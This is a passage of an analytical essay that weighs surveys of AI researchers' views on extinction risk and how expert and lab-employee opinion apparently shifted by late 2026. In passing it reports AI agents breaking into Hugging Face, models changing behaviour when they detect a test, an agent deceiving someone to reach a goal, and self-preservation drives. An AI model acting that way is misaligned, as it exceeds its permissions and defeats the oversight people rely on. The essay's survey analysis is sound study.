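Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the best-known published criticism, objects to how AI Impacts framed its questions about extinction. It links concern about extinction to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and increasingly treats AI as a threat to humanity. Critics of the movement say that speculation about the far future distracts from the harm AI already does through discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to workers' rights.

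Framing affects some of the results. Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents for the year by which HLMI would have a given chance of existing, and the other half for its chance of existing by a given year. The even-odds date was 17 years away with the first framing and 34 with the second. Asking about automating every occupation instead of every task made a larger difference, though the two sound nearly the same. The even-odds date for occupations was 2116, 69 years later than for tasks.

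Grace replies in the FAQ that AI Impacts uses several wordings for this reason, and that the different questions about extinction got similar answers. Half of the respondents also considered everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction.

That deals with the worry that a single loaded phrase produced the result. But all four questions in the table of outcomes mention extinction, so comparing them can't show what researchers would have said without that prompt. A University College London team asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question about what worried them most, and Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes the result as "a very different story". The two results are compatible, because a researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance when asked about it may well name misinformation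 when asked for their biggest worry.

Critics also object that the survey was paid for by Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on existential risk. Grace answers that funding for such work has been easy to find, so AI Impacts has little reason to please any particular donor. Much of the money went to respondents, to attract people who weren't already interested. Grace argues that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then introduce bias to thank the donor.

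This is a good answer to the charge of bending results for money, but a weaker one to the subtler worry that people who already care about extinction will choose questions about extinction, even without pressure from donors. The remedy is to let others check and reinterpret the work, which the survey does well. Grace and colleagues registered their plans for the 2023 round in advance, and published the full set of questions and the anonymised data.

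### The 85% who didn't answer

AI Impacts got no response from 85% of the people it contacted for its survey about AI's future. The most serious objection is therefore that worried researchers may have been more willing to take part.

AI Impacts tried to keep the survey's topic from influencing who took part, so the invitation described it only as "the future of AI progress". About 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything, but they saw at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Few people left later. Grace calculates that the medians would still be 5% even in a worst case where the 5% who didn't finish were the least worried of all, along with another 5% who skipped the second question on extinction.

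People might have recognised the organisers, so in 2022 Grace tried invitations with different names and logos, including MIRI's. Response rates hardly changed, though Grace says this wasn't a careful experiment.

Grace and colleagues used public information to compare random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61% as common among the respondents, and authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average researcher. Neither difference seems to have affected the results much. Industry and academic researchers gave the same median probability of extinction, 5%. Among the highly cited authors, 59% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. Among people with 20 or more years in their field, 48% did.

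Researchers in Asia also responded a little less often than average. Respondents who had studied there gave a median of 10% for the chance of extinction, twice the median for those from Europe or North America, so the lower response rate would, if anything, make the survey understate researchers' concern.

These comparisons can't rule out that two researchers of the same age, country and citation count differ in opinion. Grace's better argument uses the respondents who said they had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. People who have thought so little about a subject are unlikely to have joined a survey out of passion for it. This group's median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5%.

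Among respondents, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If 48% of non-respondents did the same, those holding this view would be a minority of all researchers. A gap of ten points is quite possible, so the claim that most researchers hold this view is fragile. For the overall share to fall to a quarter, only about 19% of non-respondents could hold it, a third of the rate among respondents, and nothing in the tests suggests a difference that large. It's fairly safe to say that a great many AI researchers took the risk seriously in 2023, but less safe to say that a majority did.

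Two older surveys gave somewhat less alarming results. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reported one of them, conducted in late 2019, in which 524 of the 2,652 researchers contacted responded. Their median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 2%, and their median for an extremely good one was 20%. Zhang had also worked on the 2016 round of ESPAI, so a difference in outlook between the organisers probably doesn't explain the lower figure. It may come from the sample or from how researchers felt that year.

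In 2022 Michael and colleagues surveyed people who had published at conferences on computational linguistics, the study of language by computer. They asked whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, and 36% agreed. Only 327 of the 6,323 people in the target population took part, about 5%, so non-response is a much bigger problem here than in ESPAI. "Plausible" is also vague. Two people who both give such a catastrophe a 5% chance could disagree about whether it is plausible, so the 36% could easily be consistent with ESPAI's figures.

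### What an answer of 5% means

Even a perfectly representative sample of researchers might give estimates that don't reflect what they believe. People who rarely think in probabilities may write 5% for anything they consider unlikely but can't dismiss, when 0.01% would be closer to their real view. The experiment in which college graduates' estimates differed nearly a millionfold supports this worry. The graduates who gave the tiny estimates had first seen examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X".

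Grace doubts that this explains the ESPAI results. Someone who thought the chance was one in a million and wanted to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or much more, and it would be strange if all of them had meant a tiny number. If the 5% were just a slip, people who had thought a lot about the subject should have given a lower figure, but their median for extinction was 9%.

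The point about whole numbers is convincing as far as rounding goes, but the examples may instead have changed the graduates' idea of what counts as a small chance. AI researchers might respond in the same way. AI Impacts could test this by giving the same examples to a random group of respondents. The higher figure among people who had thought more about the subject is also weak evidence, since worried people have more reason to think about it, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge.

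Grace says the forecasts are rough and often inconsistent, and admits that it isn't clear what respondents had in mind. Some respondents wrote in comments that they were thinking of disasters other than extinction. The direct questions covered both extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so a headline about researchers seeing a 5% chance of human extinction overstates the survey's findings.

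Grace argues that researchers are still worth asking because governments have to act on some guess about AI, and the guesses of thousands of researchers are better than the unstated assumptions of whoever is in charge. The survey is also more than good enough to disprove the claim, made by many people, that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. That claim would be very reassuring if it were true.

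## What worries researchers most, and how opinion had moved by late 2026

Eight months after ESPAI asked researchers for the odds of extinction, a team at University College London (UCL) asked a simpler, open-ended question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 3% of respondents named existential risk, and presents this as a corrective to the AI safety field's interest in long-term, speculative dangers.

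The result seems at odds with ESPAI's median estimate of a 5% chance of something like extinction, mostly because the two surveys asked different questions. They also reached different people.

### Who answered the UCL survey

The UCL team began with 43,325 papers on AI, machine learning, computer vision and computational linguistics, posted on a preprint site between January 2020 and February 2024. The papers had 165,226 authors, and in June 2024 the team wrote to 99,516 of them, chosen at random.

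ESPAI had invited only people who published at six leading venues. UCL's list also included scientists who apply AI to their own subjects and social scientists who study it. About 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, so the results are a poor guide to opinion in the frontier labs.

Of the people invited, 7,595 started the survey and 5,318 finished it. The team analysed only the 4,260 completed surveys from people who had ticked "yes" on the consent form. O'Donovan and colleagues give the response rate as 7.6%, which counts everyone who started. Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, puts it at 4% in the AI Impacts FAQ and contrasts it with ESPAI's 15%.

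Grace's comparison of the response rates is a little unfair. ESPAI's 15% includes people who answered only one question, while UCL's 4% leaves out anyone who didn't finish or didn't consent. If we count everyone who reached the end, the rates are about 14% for ESPAI and 5% for UCL. ESPAI's rate is still much higher, probably in part because it paid participants and UCL didn't. Very large surveys usually get low response rates, and an analysis Grace cites suggests about 10% is normal for a mailing list of more than 20,000.

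O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people who like answering such questions are unlikely to be typical of AI researchers. Grace adds that the team doesn't appear to have measured how respondents differed from those who didn't respond. A 5% response rate could skew the results a lot, but it isn't obvious in which direction. An unpaid survey about AI and society might attract people who worry about bias and jobs, or people who worry about extinction.

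Of the researchers surveyed, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and only 9% thought the risks were greater. In a 2023 British government survey, the corresponding figures for the public were 57% and 28%. More than a third of the public couldn't see AI improving people's lives at all, compared with fewer than 1% of the researchers.

The 87% figure doesn't mean that researchers think the risks are small. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, in which the largest group, about 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. Someone who expects AI to cure many diseases, but also thinks it has a 5% chance of killing everyone, could easily answer that the benefits outweigh the risks.

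### What went into the 3%

The open question drew 3,718 answers. One researcher sorted a tenth of them into 65 categories, and the team settled on 51 after discussing these. The team then assigned every answer by hand to up to three categories. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk ranked sixteenth, at 3.4%.

But "alignment and control" was a separate category, with 4.0%. The team could have put a fear of a superintelligence with the wrong goals in either category, or in one of three others, depending on how the respondent worded it. One respondent wrote, "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety", which the team filed under "safety". Another expected the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems became more capable, and the team filed this under "disempowerment".

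O'Donovan and colleagues did combine the categories about how people use AI, and report that nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one of malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use. They give no matching total for worries about AI itself getting out of hand, so the 25% isn't directly comparable with the 3%, which covers only part of those worries.

The table combines several kinds of worry. One answer could fall into several categories, so the true share for each group is between the share for its largest category and the sum of the shares for all its categories.

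| Kind of worry | Categories in the survey | Largest category | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people use AI | Malicious use, misuse, overuse, uncritical use | 10.6% | 26.8% |
| Who profits from AI and controls it | Power concentration, inequality, profit motives, tech companies | 3.9% | 13.0% |
| Fake or worthless content | Misinformation, manipulation, slop, telling AI from humans | 8.8% | 12.5% |
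| AI that is itself dangerous | Alignment and control, existential risk, advanced AI, safety, disempowerment | 4.0% | 12.0% |
| Wrong ideas about AI | Public understanding, hype | 5.4% | 10.5% |

The true figure for the way people use AI, nearly 25%, is close to the sum of its categories, so few answers fell into two of them. If the overlap were as small for dangerous AI, the true figure would be about 11%. It may be lower, since one sentence about a rogue superintelligence could easily count as both existential risk and alignment. Roughly 8% to 11% seems a fair guess.

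If that guess is right, a sizable minority of respondents worried about dangerous AI, about as many as worried about corporate power and less than half as many as worried about how people might use the technology.

The answers could be grouped differently. The "advanced AI" category includes a respondent who only called artificial general intelligence (AGI) "the most interesting one", which doesn't suggest a fear of catastrophe. "Malicious use" might include people worried about terrorists engineering a plague. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, writes in the Responsible AI UK article that few of the people who mentioned misuse specified what kind. Karanam also says the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", partly because more people named alignment and control.

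Researchers' worries depended partly on what they expected AI to become. About half of respondents thought AGI was inevitable, and a quarter disagreed. Among those who thought it inevitable, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Hype was the main worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. AI has advanced a great deal since 2024, so more researchers may now expect AGI. By these figures, that alone wouldn't make extinction a common answer, because few who already expected AGI gave it.

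The believers in AGI were also much more likely than the rest to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Most of them evidently welcomed the very powerful AI they expected.

### How a 5% risk fits with a different top worry

Suppose an AI researcher called Elena thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will eventually cause human extinction, and an 80% chance that faked videos will badly distort an election in her country within five years. ESPAI would correctly record her extinction estimate as 5%, and UCL would correctly record misinformation as her top worry.

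Elena can worry more about a distorted election than about extinction, even though extinction would be vastly worse, because people don't worry in proportion to average harm. Many drivers accept a small chance of dying on the road and spend far more time worrying about the mortgage. UCL asked Elena what worried her; if it had asked which danger does the most harm on average, extinction would have been the better answer.

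The UCL survey counted only each researcher's biggest worry. A researcher who ranked extinction second to misinformation therefore gave the same answer as one who named misinformation and thought an AI catastrophe was impossible. If every researcher had ranked extinction second, the result would have been 0%, so the 3% figure places no upper limit on how many researchers take the risk seriously.

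A probability question can distinguish Elena from Tom, but it can't show whether she had ever thought about extinction before someone asked. Her 5% may have been a quick guess that she soon forgot. O'Donovan and colleagues make a related criticism of ESPAI. They say it treats researchers as having special insight into the future and hides how varied and uncertain their views are. They also object that an organisation focused on existential risk runs it. They have their own leanings, though, as their paper urges policymakers to stop speculating about future risks and deal with those that already concern people.

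The open question shows what researchers think of without prompting, and for most of them in 2024 it wasn't extinction. ESPAI's results support this, because respondents rating a list of scenarios were most concerned about false information. Only ESPAI measured how likely researchers thought the worst outcome was.

A government deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe should care more about the odds researchers give than about how much they worry, since it makes sense to insure against disasters even if nobody worries about them. To judge whether researchers are complacent, it helps to know their worries too. Someone who believes there is a 5% chance of extinction and never thinks about it is complacent, but neither survey alone could detect that.

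A survey could detect it by asking the same people both questions, with the open one first so that the mention of extinction couldn't influence their answers to it. This would show how many of those who name misinformation think like Elena and how many think like Tom.

### A survey from November 2026

Both surveys took place before the break-ins by AI agents and the mathematical results of 2026, and either might have changed researchers' minds.

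Many researchers seem to have changed their minds, judging by the survey that Sandle reported in early November 2026, in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI. In ESPAI in 2023, only 35% chose a pace slower than the current one. In the UCL survey, according to Tech Brew (2025), four in ten disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% agreed.

These questions differ too much to show a trend. People who are happy with the present pace might well reject "as quickly as possible". ESPAI asked about changing the speed of all AI projects equally, while the November result concerns frontier AI. An engineer who wants faster progress in medical software and slower progress towards superintelligence might have answered "faster" in 2023 and "slow down" in 2026 without changing her mind.

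How a survey finds its respondents can matter just as much. Suppose 35% of all researchers want a slowdown, the same share as in 2023, but they are twice as likely as other researchers to answer a survey on the subject. They would make up 52% of respondents, and a newspaper could truthfully report that more than half of respondents wanted a slowdown.

The November figure shouldn't count as evidence that opinion among researchers has shifted until readers can check the survey's own account of its sample, wording, sponsor and response rate. Opinion may well have shifted, but showing that would require putting the same question to the same kind of sample in both years.

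### The letter of July 2026

Opinion inside the frontier labs became easier to find in 2026, because many employees published their views. On 28 July, in the same month that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, lab employees released a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, among others. The statement soon had 1,171 signatures.

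The signatories warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and saw "a real risk" that capabilities would then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. Fortune (2026) reports that one of their central concerns was how self-improvement and misalignment might interact. If a model with the wrong goals helps build its successor, and each generation arrives faster than the last, people have less time to notice the fault.

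They asked only that the American government support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Someone who thinks nobody should slow down today can still want the ability to do so later.

Some signatories went much further in their own comments. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Others, including Laura Weidinger, were more measured. She argued that if AI is as transformative as electricity, people should be deliberate about how they introduce it. The list of names doesn't show how many signatories agreed with Gao and how many with Weidinger.

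John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave a different reason. He signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. His point closely resembles Yudkowsky's example of the smoke-filled room, where each student kept quiet because the others looked calm. A public letter lets worried employees see how many of their colleagues are worried too, even if it changes nobody's opinion of the risk.

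The letter can't show what share of lab employees are worried, because people chose whether to sign and nobody recorded the views of those who didn't. If the companies had 10,000 employees working on AI models (an invented figure), the 1,171 signers would be about 12% of them. The other 88% might include people who disagreed, never saw the letter or feared for their jobs.

Some junior researchers may also have felt pressure to sign the letter. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, as did Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. A junior researcher takes little risk in signing a letter that the boss has signed.

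The letter does show that many lab employees, not only outsiders and a few eccentrics, think AI might get out of control. Self-selection doesn't matter much here, since more than a thousand employees is a lot whatever the total.

The events of July also seem to have changed the views of OpenAI's Sam Altman, a leading advocate of rapid progress. He called the Hugging Face breach the first he had felt "viscerally", said it had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, and later suggested that companies might have to pace AI development while society prepared. A change in one person's position is better evidence that opinion has moved than a difference between two surveys of different people. But people who change their minds attract more notice than those who don't, and Yann LeCun remained unworried after the same incident.

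### Resignation and alarm in September

In early September, Pachocki wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Two days later Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, announced that he was leaving. He warned that the industry hadn't internalised the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence (Chivers, *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, 2026).

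Pachocki and Coxon, who used the same verb, complained mainly that colleagues acted as if the risk were small, not that they believed it was. People who work beside these researchers are better placed to notice this than someone running a survey, but they may also be quick to assume that a colleague who disagrees with them hasn't properly thought about it.

Other researchers soon added their own warnings. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI "in the very near term". The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, who put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more and called this "ridiculously high".

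Nanda's number is less unusual than his calling it ridiculous. In 2023, nearly half of ESPAI's respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and presumably most of them didn't call it ridiculous. Christiano's estimate stands out because of how soon he thinks disaster could come. His September figure of 15% covered only three years, while ESPAI's questions covered the next 100 years or had no time limit.

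In 2026, some prominent insiders publicly treated odds of this size as an emergency and expected the danger within a few years. But the public estimates from that year don't show that insiders had become much more pessimistic about the eventual outcome than researchers were in 2023.

These people are even more self-selected than the letter's signatories. Coxon is only one person. His resignation is good evidence that he meant what he said, because leaving a leading lab means giving up a lot, but people can also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. Christiano and Nanda both work on making AI safe, and people tend to choose that work because they already think AI is dangerous. Reporters covering an alarming resignation also have more reason to call people who share the alarm than people who don't.

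Resignations can also distort opinion inside a lab. If the most worried researchers leave, the lab could survey its remaining staff and truthfully report that average concern had fallen, even though nobody had become less worried.

*The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) describes an industry that is increasingly alarmed but struggles to turn its warnings into action. According to Axios, AI executives and researchers increasingly believe that they can't safely slow down alone, and want governments or other outsiders to restrain everyone at once. They may be sincere, since a lab that stopped by itself would lose its lead without stopping its rivals. But the position is also easy to hold, because it requires nothing of a company until a government agrees.

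In late November, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic doubted that their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. These employees have seen systems that nobody outside the companies can test, so their fears deserve some weight and are a good reason for outside inspectors to examine the models. But the report is a poor basis for estimating what a typical employee believes, because "many" could mean thirty people or a thousand, and employees who talk to reporters, like those who sign letters, are not a random sample.

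### The safety leaders' 25%

In February 2026, 59 people at the Summit on Existential Security, a gathering of leading figures in AI safety and existential risk, answered a survey. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or disempowerment by 2100 was 25%. ESPAI's median respondent gave a 5% chance of AI causing such an outcome over a longer period, the next 100 years.

The leaders have thought about the question far more than most AI researchers, which is a reason to take their answer seriously. But they also chose to spend their careers on the risk, and that alone could explain why their answer differs from other researchers'.

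Suppose that 1,000 researchers all have the same information, but 100 of them put the risk at 25% and the other 900 put it at 3%. Half of the worried group go into safety work, along with 1% of the rest. The safety field then consists of 50 worried people and nine others, so its median estimate is 25%, while the median among all 1,000 researchers is still 3%.

The way organisers chose who attended the summit may have narrowed the range of views further. One critic complained of an echo chamber in which organisers invite people partly for their shared ideas, have them read memos by the group's central members, and then present the poll as the verdict of the field's leaders. The critic guessed that those invited represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The 25% figure is therefore best read as the view of one influential part of the safety movement, whose members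 help decide where its money and staff go.

When the survey asked where extra resources should go, those members leaned slightly against putting them into the problem of takeover by misaligned AI, which surprised the people who wrote up the results. One reader found the question confusing and doubted that the answer meant much. But the leaders could consistently think that a takeover is quite likely and that extra resources would do more good elsewhere. They might believe, for instance, that takeover already had most of the field's attention and that other ways for AI to end in disaster had too little.

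## Whether low concern comes from ignorance, incentives or judgement

Most AI researchers rate the danger of AI much lower than safety specialists do, and few name it as their chief worry. They may not know the arguments for alarm, they may know them but have money or reputation at stake in rejecting them, or they may have considered them fairly and found them weak. The explanation matters because the researchers' low concern gives other people a reason to doubt the arguments only if the researchers have heard them.

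### How well researchers know the arguments

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people with machine learning experience how well they knew several ideas from AI safety. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) The respondents also rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree").

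The answers formed two clusters. People who thought that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that people could always turn them off, that talk of catastrophe was overstated, and that the world should build AGI soon. Field calls this the view of AI as a controllable tool. The opposite cluster was the view of AI as an uncontrollable agent. People who thought that advanced AIs would develop a drive to preserve themselves also tended to think that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Many respondents held a mixture of the two views.

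| Statement | Agreed | Academics' average | Industry's average | Safety researchers' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.86 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.35 | 3.36 | 3.71 |
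| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.29 | 1.86 | 2.14 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |

The high agreement in the last row (78% in the paper's abstract) is weak evidence of a consensus, because it's easy to agree that researchers should be concerned about something. Since 77% agreed with that statement and 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both.

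Field's main evidence of ignorance concerns "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on or acquiring money and computing power, because these help with almost any goal. Russell's coffee-fetching robot is an example. The abstract says that only 21% of respondents had heard of the idea, but in the body of the paper 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. More respondents, 47%, knew the alignment problem well or fairly well.

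Some respondents who did not know the term "instrumental convergence" had evidently met the idea under another name or worked it out for themselves. Just over half of all respondents thought that self-preservation drives would emerge in advanced AIs, which is a large part of what the term means. Safety researchers were less familiar than the others with some standard concepts in machine learning.

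### Whether knowledge causes concern

Respondents who knew more about safety were slightly more worried. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23. Squaring that figure gives about 0.05, so differences in familiarity account for roughly 5% of the variation in opinion, which is too little to justify Field's description of the relationship as strong.

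The causation may also run the other way. Someone who already fears AI has a reason to read about it, and will pick up the vocabulary. Safety researchers are the clearest case, and the sample included some on purpose. Most of these researchers came from ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge that also funded the survey.

Safety researchers could account for a good part of the pattern. Among respondents who knew about "scalable oversight", meaning ways for people to supervise AI more capable than themselves, 15% thought we can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, so there seem to have been seven of them, and their average of 1.29 on this question is possible only if none of them agreed. If 20 people knew about scalable oversight, including all seven safety researchers, then three of the other 13 agreed, or 23%. Leaving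 out the safety researchers would then shrink the gap between those who knew the idea and those who didn't from 26 percentage points to 18.

Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, and only about 10% responded. People who already cared about AI safety may have been more willing to answer. If so, researchers in general know even less about it than the respondents did.

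Field also included a small experiment, which can separate cause from effect better than a correlation can. Each respondent read one of four passages, chosen at random. One was by Russell, another was Bill Joy's warning about technology in general, and a third was a dramatic account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth, for comparison, was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Respondents then rated the nine statements again, and their answers hardly changed. But only 87 people got that far, or about 22 per passage, and the reading took under five minutes. The experiment is good evidence that a short extract won't transform many people's views, but it was too small to detect a modest effect.

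### What researchers said in conversation

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, gave researchers much longer to consider the arguments. In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 researchers, nearly all chosen from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML. Gates presented the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. About three-quarters of the researchers had heard of AI safety, but only 41% of AI alignment.

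At some point in the conversation, 55 of the 97 interviewees said that the argument about designers' intentions was valid, and 30 of those 55 had never heard of alignment. If 41% of all the interviewees had heard of it, then about 63% of that group accepted the argument, compared with about 53% of the rest. Many people evidently found the argument convincing without having heard of alignment before, and not everyone who had heard of it agreed.

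People who disagreed mostly gave reasons. Some expected engineers to solve alignment in the normal course of building AI, or to catch any problems in testing before release. Others thought that nobody would give a powerful machine such a badly chosen objective, that perfect alignment wasn't necessary, or that society copes even though people are imperfectly aligned with one another. The most common replies to the argument about shutdown were that designers would choose objectives that avoided the problem and that people or other AIs would oversee the system. Yann LeCun, who has heard the opposing arguments, holds many of these views.

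Some of these replies were easier to believe in early 2022 than they are now. An engineer who thought then that testing would catch bad behaviour hadn't seen models change their behaviour when they detect a test. That engineer was wrong about how the technology would develop, but could still have known the argument.

Of the 58 interviewees Gates asked, 24 said they had changed their mind about something during the conversation. Five or six months later, 51% of those who replied to a follow-up said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. These effects are much larger than those of Field's short readings, which suggests that ignorance explains some of the low concern.

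However, the figures probably overstate how well the method works. Few of the people Gates contacted agreed to take part, and those who did were probably friendlier than average. Gates also tended not to ask people whether they had changed their minds if they seemed very unlikely to have. There was no comparison group that had an equally long conversation about something else.

Ignorance about who is working on safety may matter more than ignorance of the arguments. Many interviewees assumed that others, such as governments or the leading companies, were handling safety or would deal with it in time. A researcher who believes this can understand every argument about misaligned AI and still do nothing. Correcting the belief requires facts about how many people work on the problem, which are easier to convey than a philosophical argument.

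### Money, careers and reputation

Incentives can change what people say without changing what they believe. Kahn's anonymous sources on OpenAI, some of whom feared for their shares, were worried about safety but would have seemed calm from their public statements.

The more serious charge is motivated reasoning, in which people's interests shape what they sincerely believe. Suppose an engineer with $3 million in shares in an AI company reads two essays, one arguing that the company's work is safe and the other that the work should stop. She looks for mistakes in the second essay and finds some, as nearly every essay has some. She reads the first with relief and doesn't look as hard. If she then answers a survey about the odds of disaster, she will honestly give a low number.

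If incentives commonly lowered concern, researchers in industry should be calmer than those in universities, who have less to lose. There is a little evidence that they are. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. But they were also more likely to name hype as their main worry (7% against 4%), which we wouldn't expect if they were trying to protect their firms' share prices.

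Other surveys found little or no difference. ESPAI's median chance of extinction was the same in both sectors. In Field's survey, industry respondents were slightly more inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated, but slightly less inclined to say that safety work wastes time. There seem to have been only 14 industry respondents, since their averages are all multiples of 1/14. Chance could easily produce gaps of that size.

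A comparison between sectors can't rule out incentives that the whole field shares. A professor may hope for a grant from an AI company, or have students who want jobs at one. Anyone who has spent 20 years making machines more intelligent also has a reason to want that work to turn out well, whoever paid for it. A better test would follow the same researchers as they join and leave frontier labs, and check whether their risk estimates fall when they acquire shares and rise when they sell them.

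Career concerns probably influence what researchers work on more than what they believe. Of 55 people in Gates's interviews who discussed working on alignment, 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of them said they would first need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or some incentive. These are ordinary considerations for a doctoral student who has to publish to graduate. The funding and fellowships that have appeared since 2022 should have made the choice to work on alignment easier.

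Safety researchers have incentives too. Their salaries depend on donors who believe the danger is serious, and a researcher who decided it wasn't would have to look for another job and might lose friends. Field did the survey through a safety fellowship and concluded that there is a "concerning gap" in AI experts' knowledge of safety, which supports the case for more safety education. This doesn't make the finding wrong, and Field published enough detail for readers to see the problems with it.

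Suspicion about such motives can also distort the evidence. According to Scientific American, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions in the ESPAI survey but declined to answer them because he thought many came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. If many other sceptics did the same, the survey would overstate how worried researchers are.

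People on both sides have incentives, which is a good reason to check everyone's arguments carefully. But incentives are a poor way to decide who is right, since an engineer with $3 million in shares may still be correct that her company's work is safe.

### What counts as evidence

Machine-learning researchers usually settle disputes by experiment. If someone says a new training method works better than the old one, others run both on the same tests and compare the scores. The field adopted this habit because many elegant theories about intelligence had failed to produce working machines. An argument about how a superintelligent system would behave can't be tested this way, because no such system exists.

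Field describes the difference using a distinction borrowed from the researcher Jacob Steinhardt. Researchers who take an engineering approach start from the failures of current systems and ask which will get worse. Those who take a philosophical approach start from very advanced systems and reason about what they would do, using thought experiments that may be implausible for any present machine. One respondent who had read Field's passages complained, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Another objected to predicting the future by extending a line on a graph.

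Some of Gates's interviewees also said they would need to see examples of the problem in current systems before they worked on alignment. Researchers who studied vision or language were less likely to accept the argument about designers' intentions, while those who worked on nearer-term safety problems were more likely to. People who described their field as reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error from rewards, were also fairly receptive, perhaps because they had watched programs find unintended ways to earn a reward. There were few interviewees in each field, but the pattern is what one would expect if researchers judged the argument partly by their own experience.

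This is a reasonable standard for deciding which papers to publish, but it works less well for a disaster that people might not survive. Smaller failures have since supplied some of the missing evidence, including a real agent deceiving someone to reach its goal.

If researchers in 2022 were calm mainly because they lacked examples, their concern should have risen a good deal by late 2026. If they were calm because of their shares, it should have risen less at the companies whose value depends most on AI. The letter from more than a thousand lab employees and Sam Altman's change of tone after the Hugging Face break-in fit the first explanation better, though Altman and the signatories are not a representative sample of researchers.

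### Who is most certain

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who had studied the guidance of nuclear missiles, thought it too simple to expect those who know a technology best to trust it most. MacKenzie (1998), in *The Certainty Trough*, proposed a curve showing how uncertain people are about a technology as their distance from it increases. Uncertainty is high among the people who produce knowledge about the technology, because they know how messy their tests are. It falls to a trough among people one step removed, who rely on the technology or manage it and see mainly the official results. It rises again among outsiders who distrust the institutions involved or favour a rival technology.

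An engineer who has seen a guidance system fail on the test bench may trust it less than an officer who has read only its official accuracy figures.

O'Donovan and colleagues say that their survey supports this pattern for AI, with more uncertainty among the researchers closest to the technology than in a public debate led by a few powerful voices. Their results do show that researchers have more varied worries than the public debate suggests, but people with different worries can each be certain of their own. To test MacKenzie's curve, the team would have had to measure how sure people at different distances from the technology were of the same claim, and they report no such comparison.

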